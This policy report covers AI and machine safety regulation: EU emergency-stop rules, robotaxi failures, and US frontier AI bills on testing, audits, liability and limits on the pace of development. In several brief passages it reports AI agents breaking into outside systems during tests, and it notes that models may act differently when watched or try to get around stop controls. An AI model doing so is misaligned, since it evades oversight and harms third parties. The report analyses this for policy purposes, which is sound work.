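The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Most machines must have at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing the stop must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it. The regulation exempts hand-held tools and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop is a backup, so manufacturers cannot fit one in place of proper guards.

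Technical standards supply the engineering detail. Manufacturers don't have to follow them, but if they follow one that the EU has formally recognised, the law presumes that their machines meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first.

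ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, calls for an emergency stop and a separate protective stop. The protective stop can work automatically, for example when someone opens the gate of the robot's enclosure. Workers who program a robot from close by also hold a switch that stops it if they let go or grip too hard.

Some of the EU's rules apply to machines that learn or travel by themselves. A self-learning control system must not take a machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received the command. If an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless warehouse truck, needs remote supervision, the supervisor must be able to stop it or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while supervision is inactive.

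The EU has also made this regulation, rather than the AI Act, the main law for AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems, including the stop button in Article 14, no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation. Robots will still need an emergency stop in the meantime, but AI-specific duties could be missing for about eighteen months.

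The regulation also has larger gaps. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, military machines and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It may also exclude a home robot that counts as a household appliance under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment.

### The European Parliament's kill switches

In January 2017 the news agency AFP reported in *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* that members of the European Parliament wanted urgent rules on robots. The full Parliament approved a resolution on such rules on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, according to its summary of the vote, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

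The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was milder than the headline. It mentions kill switches once, in an annex containing a model "licence" for designers, which says they should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law, mainly to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. It asked the Commission only to take the annex's principles into account.

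The Commission never proposed that directive. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the Commission replied that existing EU laws, including the machinery rules, already applied to robots. This was correct for emergency stops, which the 2006 machinery directive already required on most machines. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which expressly covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

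### Driverless cars in California

California's rule for driverless cars, in force since 1 July 2026, covers moving a car as well as stopping it. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, the manufacturer must connect emergency officials to a remote human operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Police and firefighters must have access to any manual override the car has. Officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company must send its fleet the instruction within two minutes.

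A stopped car can itself be an emergency, as a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed. Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The new rule should shorten phone waits, but it sets no deadline for clearing the road.

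The state can now also stop part of a service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes powers to limit a fleet's size, speed and area, and the weather it drives in. Before April, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and issued a software update, while its cars kept driving on local streets.

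### When standing still is dangerous

A conventional industrial robot repeats programmed movements inside an enclosure, where it can usually stop safely. A robot driven by a general AI model can follow spoken instructions and work out its own movements around people, in places its manufacturer has never seen. Whether it can stop safely depends on what it is doing at the time.

| Machine | Danger if it simply stops or loses power | A possible safer state |
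|---|---|---|
| Car in fast traffic | Other vehicles hit it | Parked on the hard shoulder or at the next exit |
| Drone in flight | It falls on someone | Landed in a clear place |
| Robot lifting a patient | It drops the patient or leaves them suspended | Holding the patient securely, with a way for staff to lower them by hand |

EU law already requires some machines to limit danger when they lose power or a connection. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may not drop what it is holding when the power or network fails. The EU's 2019 rules on drones require many models to have a predictable way to regain a lost radio link or to end the flight with less danger to people below.

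Robotaxis mostly run on software built for driving, but their accidents show how hard it can be to choose a safe state. In October 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 35 metres in that time. The California State Assembly's paper traces the shutdown to a tiny rounding error, which a diagnostic check wrongly flagged as a fault in the car's location.

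Two years later, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is usually safer than blocking the road.

Choosing a safe state therefore takes judgement, and the system that normally makes this choice may be the one that has failed. A separate, simpler controller with its own access to sensors and brakes could take over. California now requires manufacturers to describe how a car reaches a "minimal risk condition" and, if it cannot reach one, how it comes to a controlled stop. A law on robots could require manufacturers to demonstrate both with the main AI model switched off.

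### When the model runs elsewhere

A robot might depend on a model in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. If its arm moves at one metre per second and a stop command takes half a second to travel through the network, the arm will move another 50 centimetres before the command arrives. If the connection has failed, the command will never arrive. An emergency stop should therefore act directly on the robot's motors and brakes. The Machinery Regulation supports this approach by requiring autonomous mobile machines to perform their own safety functions even when they take orders remotely.

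A government could also cause this kind of failure deliberately. If thousands of robots had depended on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the order that took it offline would have left them all without a controller. If the law lets officials shut down a model, it should therefore also require robot makers to ensure their machines can reach a safe state without that model.

Shared software can also stop a whole fleet by accident. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered their safety stops. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), some stood in the middle lane of ring roads. A police officer quoted by GDN Online said that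 the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars.

A safety stop that works well for one car can block a city when 100 cars use it at once. Remote staff may not be able to cope. If 100 cars stop and ten operators each take six minutes to move a car, the last car will be in the way for an hour. Regulators could require companies to show how quickly they can clear a whole fleet, and to install software updates on a few cars first.

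### Which rules suit software

Several rules for machines would work for software agents with little change. A stop command should override whatever an agent is doing, and only a deliberate decision should restart the agent. The Machinery Regulation requires the stop controls on linked machines to also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For an agent, that would include any helper agents it has started. The Metropolitan Railway's rule about silence would require an agent to pause if it loses contact with its monitor. Like a chemical plant, an agent may need to shut down in a set order, so that it leaves no task half finished.

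Operators also have to check what a stopped system leaves behind. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes on. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the train's other brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to cancel its scheduled tasks and passwords.

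The escalator's stop button is a poor model for software. Bystanders can see that a rider is trapped, but they can seldom see that an AI agent is copying files. A public stop button for a model with millions of users would also attract saboteurs.

The greatest difference between ordinary machines and AI models, as Perez points out, is that ordinary machines do not work against their own stop controls. Only momentum keeps a train moving after the driver brakes, so engineers can test the brakes and expect similar results next time. An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, or look for a way around the control.

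A robot driven by such a model could do the same, but unlike software alone, it has a body that people can stop with a switch wired directly to its motors and brakes. The switch will work whatever the model computes, as long as the robot cannot disable it or keep people away from it. The law should therefore require a stop control that works independently of the model, and a safe state suited to the robot's task.

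## What other precautions could a law require of developers?

Isolation and stop controls limit the damage once an AI system has started to misbehave. In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress drafted bills that would add earlier safeguards. Some would have outsiders test models and audit companies. One would make developers financially liable for what their agents do and let officials limit how fast models improve.

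The most detailed proposals are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, relied on published safety plans and audits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the most capable systems.

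| Bill | Who tests or audits | Who can block a model | Stage | When in force | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | Before internal use and before release | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | States may go further |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing a license | Before release | — | States may go further |
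| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government | Company-wide checks, covering release and internal use | In the July version, frameworks and audits after a year | In the revised version, states may go further |
| Great American AI Act | Third-party auditors | A court, if the developer breaks the rules | Company-wide checks | FRONTIER replaced the draft in July | Suspends laws on development for three years |
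| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | The agency; superintelligence is illegal | Development | The pause lasts until the agency has rules | — |

None of these was law on 5 December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three main bills. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day. The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026). Lori Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not joined the new version. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban on 3 September, when it was unclear how much support the bill would get, according to Axios' *Bernie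 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

### Tests before a model is used

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company's staff used it, and again before release. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required government tests only before a model reached the market, according to Biometric Update. Those tests would not have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

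Tests are good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs. If evaluators ran 1,000 tests on a model with that failure rate, they would have a 96% chance of missing the failure. They would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A company may also change the model after it has passed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a new disclosure after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or publishing the weights. The regulator would have 180 days to write the detailed criteria. All the bill's examples concern how a company deploys a model, so officials would have to decide whether further training inside the company also counts.

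### Independent auditors

An auditor examines the company as well as the model. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire auditors to check whether their controls work as intended. The July FRONTIER text would go further for the largest developers.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions were good enough. The accord's auditors don't make that judgement, and California's SB 53 doesn't require it.

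The July text defines precautions as "good enough" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and sees a 4% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes. At 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within two percentage points. A company could also justify enormous risks by predicting enormous benefits, whereas a fixed limit on the probability of disaster would be harder to argue with.

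The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the focus on heavy spenders as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. That focus would also exempt a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

Developers would choose and pay the firms that perform the yearly audits. The July text forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other, but an auditor still wants to be hired again the next year. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. The July text gives verification organisations a reason to be stricter, because the regulator would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had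 verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. An organisation could protect itself by recommending every remedy it could think of, so officials would also have to watch for long lists that hide the important items.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private assessors are necessary. It argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new industry of private firms.

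### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act places federal evaluators inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They can walk into the control room and read the logs, and the commission moves them to another site after several years so that they do not grow too close to the operator.

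An evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June, which staff did not treat as a reason to stop the tests. That would have helped only if the evaluator had understood the alert and could quickly reach someone with the power to stop the tests. The law should therefore give evaluators access to live monitoring and a direct line to the official who issues orders. It should also forbid companies from penalising staff who talk to evaluators.

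This arrangement depends on evaluators who are hard to hire. Anyone able to evaluate a frontier model could earn far more by building one, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the company later may be reluctant to anger it. Companies will also worry that an evaluator who moves to a competitor will take their secrets along. Waiting periods before evaluators could join an AI developer would reduce both problems but make hiring even harder.

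Support for placing independent monitors within AI companies extends beyond SAFE's sponsors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called them one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them everywhere. His own bill, however, assigns the testing to independent verification organisations.

### A license or a power to block

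Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, the developer could not release it. This is the main difference from a law that only gives the government power to block a release, under which the developer could release the model unless officials objected in time.

A license therefore protects the public better when officials are overworked or unsure, but their delays hurt the developer and its customers. Legislators often try to limit the delay by setting a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which federal evaluators would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed the deadline. Such a requirement works only to the extent that evaluators can finish their tests in time.

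MONITOR's licensing would also start late. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without applying for a license, unless other duties applied earlier. Requiring a license for internal use as well would close this gap. But companies use many intermediate versions of a model, so the rule would have to exempt any version that was no more capable than one already approved.

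### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Reports of accidents and near misses can warn a regulator about dangers that tests did not find. The July FRONTIER text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk

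The item on deception excludes tests designed to provoke it, but the item on loss of control has no such exception. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July break-in, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might have allowed the company not to report it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act's list had left out deception. However, incidents on that list did not have to cause actual harm to be reportable.

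The July text's definitions do not explain "loss of control". A cautious lawyer might have reported the note that an OpenAI agent left for others in May, while another lawyer might have called it a harmless bug. The regulator would need to publish examples, including some near misses.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it may prefer not to look. Aviation has a partial remedy. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for companies that report promptly and raise them sharply for companies that conceal problems. It would still need to require companies to keep logs and search them.

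Employees can report some problems that other precautions miss, and a law could protect them from retaliation for doing so. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning of existential risk. Resigning attracts attention, but it also ends the person's access to evidence. Protected employees could report a problem and stay. The Great American AI Act would have extended the best state protections nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

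Such protection works only after the fact, when a dismissed employee has to persuade a court that the company was retaliating. In a team of ten, managers may also guess who made a confidential report. American securities law gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money collected as a reward when penalties exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so a similar reward would do little there without larger fines.

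### Liability for what agents do

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in much better than hacking laws do, because the victim would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it.

Liability works less well when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It saves the public an average of $1 billion a year. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the company an average of only $100 million a year, which is less than it costs. The company would have to be worth at least $30 billion to break even on the precaution.

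Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could charge a careless company more. Since 1957 American nuclear operators have had to carry accident insurance, and they now also share the cost of any accident that exceeds a single operator's policy. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety. It could not cover the largest disasters, which Anthropic has warned may be more than the entire insurance industry could pay for.

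Courts would also have to decide what "unintended" means. If a customer tells an agent to obtain a document by any means, and the agent breaks into a server, the developer will argue that the customer asked for the break-in. A similar dispute would arise over a modified open-weight model. The law could make the operator and the developer jointly liable and let them divide the damages, so that the victim is at least compensated.

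Congress might offer developers a safe harbor in exchange for accepting other duties, protecting a company from lawsuits as long as it has followed the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbor, to make up for weak testing rules. A company with complete protection would have no reason to fix a danger that the regulator overlooked.

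### Limits on the pace of development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the signatories did not promise to do so.

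In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Lau and colleagues also report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Other critics thought the danger was real but doubted Anthropic's commitment. In October *Politico* published a draft federal law that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a launch if a model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of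 control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after some safety advocates reacted angrily. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still propose rules that suit its own business, so legislators should judge its drafts separately from its essays.

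The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, already tests models by agreement with developers. The bill would let it require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

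The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 50% faster. The following generations would take 8 months, about 5, and less than 4. If nothing interfered, every later generation would arrive within 36 months of the start. In practice, chip shortages and the time experiments take would slow this, and nobody knows by how much. But a regulator that reviewed its rules once a year could still miss several generations near the end of that period.

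Officials could limit either the computing used to train a model or the model's capabilities. Computing is easier to measure in advance, but if a rule lets training compute grow threefold a year and better methods make each operation three times as productive in a year, the effective growth is ninefold. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but a developer may not know how capable a model is until after training. The rule would therefore have to specify what happens to a model that exceeds the limit. For example, it could require the company to lock the model away until the limit rises.

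A requirement for human oversight can become a formality. If agents propose 10,000 changes to a company's code a day and 20 engineers review them over eight hours, each engineer has less than a minute per change. To avoid this, a law might set a minimum review time or require that people make certain decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or change the tests a model must pass.

Two milder proposals would collect the information needed to set any such limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill that responds to the employees' statement, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. Neither proposal would slow developers down, but officials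 are unlikely to set a sensible limit on automated research if they have never measured it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would skip the measuring stage and permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced development until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill defines the forbidden systems partly as those that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under a broad reading, that could cover models already on sale, which outperform most people at programming, mathematics and much else. A second definition, covering systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger the sponsors describe. Common Dreams reports that the ban would also cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

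The pause has no fixed end. MeriTalk describes the new regulator as a cabinet-level agency, so a president could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, or end it early by approving weak rules. Most of SAFE's duties, by contrast, would start only 18 months after it became law. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase about elevenfold in that time.

### Could a regulator do the work?

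Several of these plans rely on CAISI, which is small. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, from Granted AI, puts its operating budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $10 million, unchanged for two years. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. The Great American AI Act would have authorised that sum for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but Congress would still have had to vote separately to provide the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the cost of developing frontier models, so the obstacle is more Congress's willingness to pay than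 the amount required.

With too few staff, officials would not have time to test every model. If five developers each release six models a year, officials would have 30 to test. Two teams that spend six weeks on each model can finish about 17 a year. The other 13 would have to wait under a licensing law, or would be released untested under a law that sets a deadline for testing. SAFE's tests before internal use would add to the queue.

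Officials need access to the models too. The Institute for Progress reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after the model's release. A law could require developers to give the regulator access as soon as their own staff begin using a model. Evaluators would need their own secure computers for the most sensitive tests, and these are part of the set-up cost.

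The regulator's independence may be harder to secure than its budget. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). His letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the unit. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had gone further, and that staff at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

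Coordination with the White House is not improper in itself, since the president is responsible for national security. But a government that can block models could use an evaluator it influences to punish one company or approve a favoured company's product. The June order against Anthropic's models raised this concern even without a licensing law. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The legal research group LawAI criticised the government for using powers designed for other purposes without giving the company due process, and called for legislation.

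The main bills would keep the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge. Congress could require Senate confirmation instead, but it probably could not stop a president from dismissing the official, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may remove the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

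Publication is a more practical safeguard. A statute could require the evaluators to send their findings to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, and to publish a version without dangerous details within a fixed period. A Secretary who overruled them would have to give written reasons, which a company could challenge in court. If the Secretary let a dangerous model through, Congress would at least have the evaluators' warning.

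## How much innovation would such laws cost?

A law on AI development can hold back innovation in four ways. Companies spend money on compliance and release products later. Some projects never start, because the expected profit no longer covers the extra expense or risk. Large firms may also gain an advantage over small ones, which have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and auditors. Which effects are largest depends on the law. For example, a licensing requirement mainly delays products, while the main effect of having to publish a safety plan is added expense.

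### Compliance spending

Direct spending is the easiest of these costs to estimate and, for a frontier developer, probably the smallest. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU's rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. For models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, it put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment in the model. At the highest estimate, a developer investing $1 billion in a model would spend $13.4 million on compliance.

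The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, used the result to recommend stricter rules. It made the estimate before the EU had finalized the duties. But even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be below 7% of the investment.

Official European figures cover high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that suppliers of high-risk systems would spend at most €100–500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verifying it. The Commission expects these costs to be about 34% higher without agreed technical standards. That percentage comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI, and about 40% of them gave no figure.

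The same document estimates that the Commission's proposed amendments would save €297–433 million a year. More than half would come from dropping a duty to train staff in using AI. The Commission calculated that saving by assuming the duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. It was defending a proposal to simplify the law, so it had some interest in finding large savings.

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but does not estimate what developers will spend.

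Costs can multiply when several states pass different laws. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that such a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that one federal law should replace it. This objection is strongest where the laws conflict, but California's and New York's laws on frontier models are so similar that a company complying with one has done most of the work of complying with the other.

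### Delay

Companies often say that regulation slows them down. In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, and a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The group campaigns against heavy regulation of small developers, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding.

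In the survey, 44% of small American companies also reported delays, though the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. If the two groups are otherwise alike, Europe's stricter rules account for the difference of about 16 percentage points. The survey does not show whether the delays lasted a week or a year.

Uncertainty about a rule can delay a product as much as the rule itself. A company that does not know which standard it will have to meet may wait to find out, or build to one standard and then have to rebuild. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop and found significant practical hurdles even before the AI Act's first provisions had taken full effect.

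Few of the companies in these studies build frontier models. For those that do, the length of any official review probably matters more than the paperwork. Industry objected to the 90-day review in the draft of Trump's executive order, and the signed version allowed 30 days. The review was voluntary and would have cost developers little money, so their objection suggests that two extra months of delay matter a lot to them.

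### Projects that never start

Nobody can count the products that a law prevented, so economists look for a sudden change when it takes effect. The best-known attempt, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%.

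The missing apps included successes as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will become popular, so when costs rise they abandon some that would have succeeded. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

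In a response, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attribute the disappearances to a cleanup by Google, which was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on such a scale for the first time. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the privacy law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop, although the law applied there too. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Google store's revenue, which makes it harder to see why a European law would remove a third of the world's apps.

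The critics do not claim that the law had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and this evidence does not depend on what Google removed. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had gone out of business, but it confirms that the law ended some projects and suggests that the estimate of a third is too high.

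Investors may also have become more cautious. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in Europe and the United States, before and after the privacy law. In Europe's data-heavy industries, the number of funding rounds with American investors but no European partner fell by 19.2% relative to the others. The figure does not measure the fall in total investment, since American investors could still invest alongside European ones.

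A law can also attract investment. Soares (2026) compared European start-ups covered by the EU's crypto-asset regulation with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The regulation raised quarterly venture funding for the European firms by 7–9%. A plausible reason is that investors had feared something worse, such as a ban, and now knew what was legal. The gain went to established start-ups, as late-stage funding rose by 14–17% while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

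The app study is a poor guide to a law like SB 53, which covers a handful of companies with revenue above $500 million. It is a better guide to a law that would reach thousands of small firms building products on AI models. Those firms' successes are also hard to predict. OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular when it launched it as a "research preview" in 2022.

### The advantage to large firms

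Legislators often exempt small firms to spare them the expense, but an exemption can discourage them from growing. French companies with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tested whether these rules make companies innovate less. They linked the tax records of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 to patents.

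Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dipped just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the threshold, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as one would expect if they were avoiding growth.

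Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only patents for incremental improvements fell. Firms that had to cross the threshold seem to have preferred inventions large enough to justify the extra duties.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* finds that unusually many French firms have 49 employees according to tax records, where employers declare their own size, but not according to social security records of individual workers. Many employers apparently understate their size instead of limiting it. Some of the firms that Aghion and colleagues placed below the threshold may therefore have been above it, which makes the 5.7% figure less certain. Misreporting alone would not explain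 why these firms responded less to new demand, although firms that misreport may differ in other ways.

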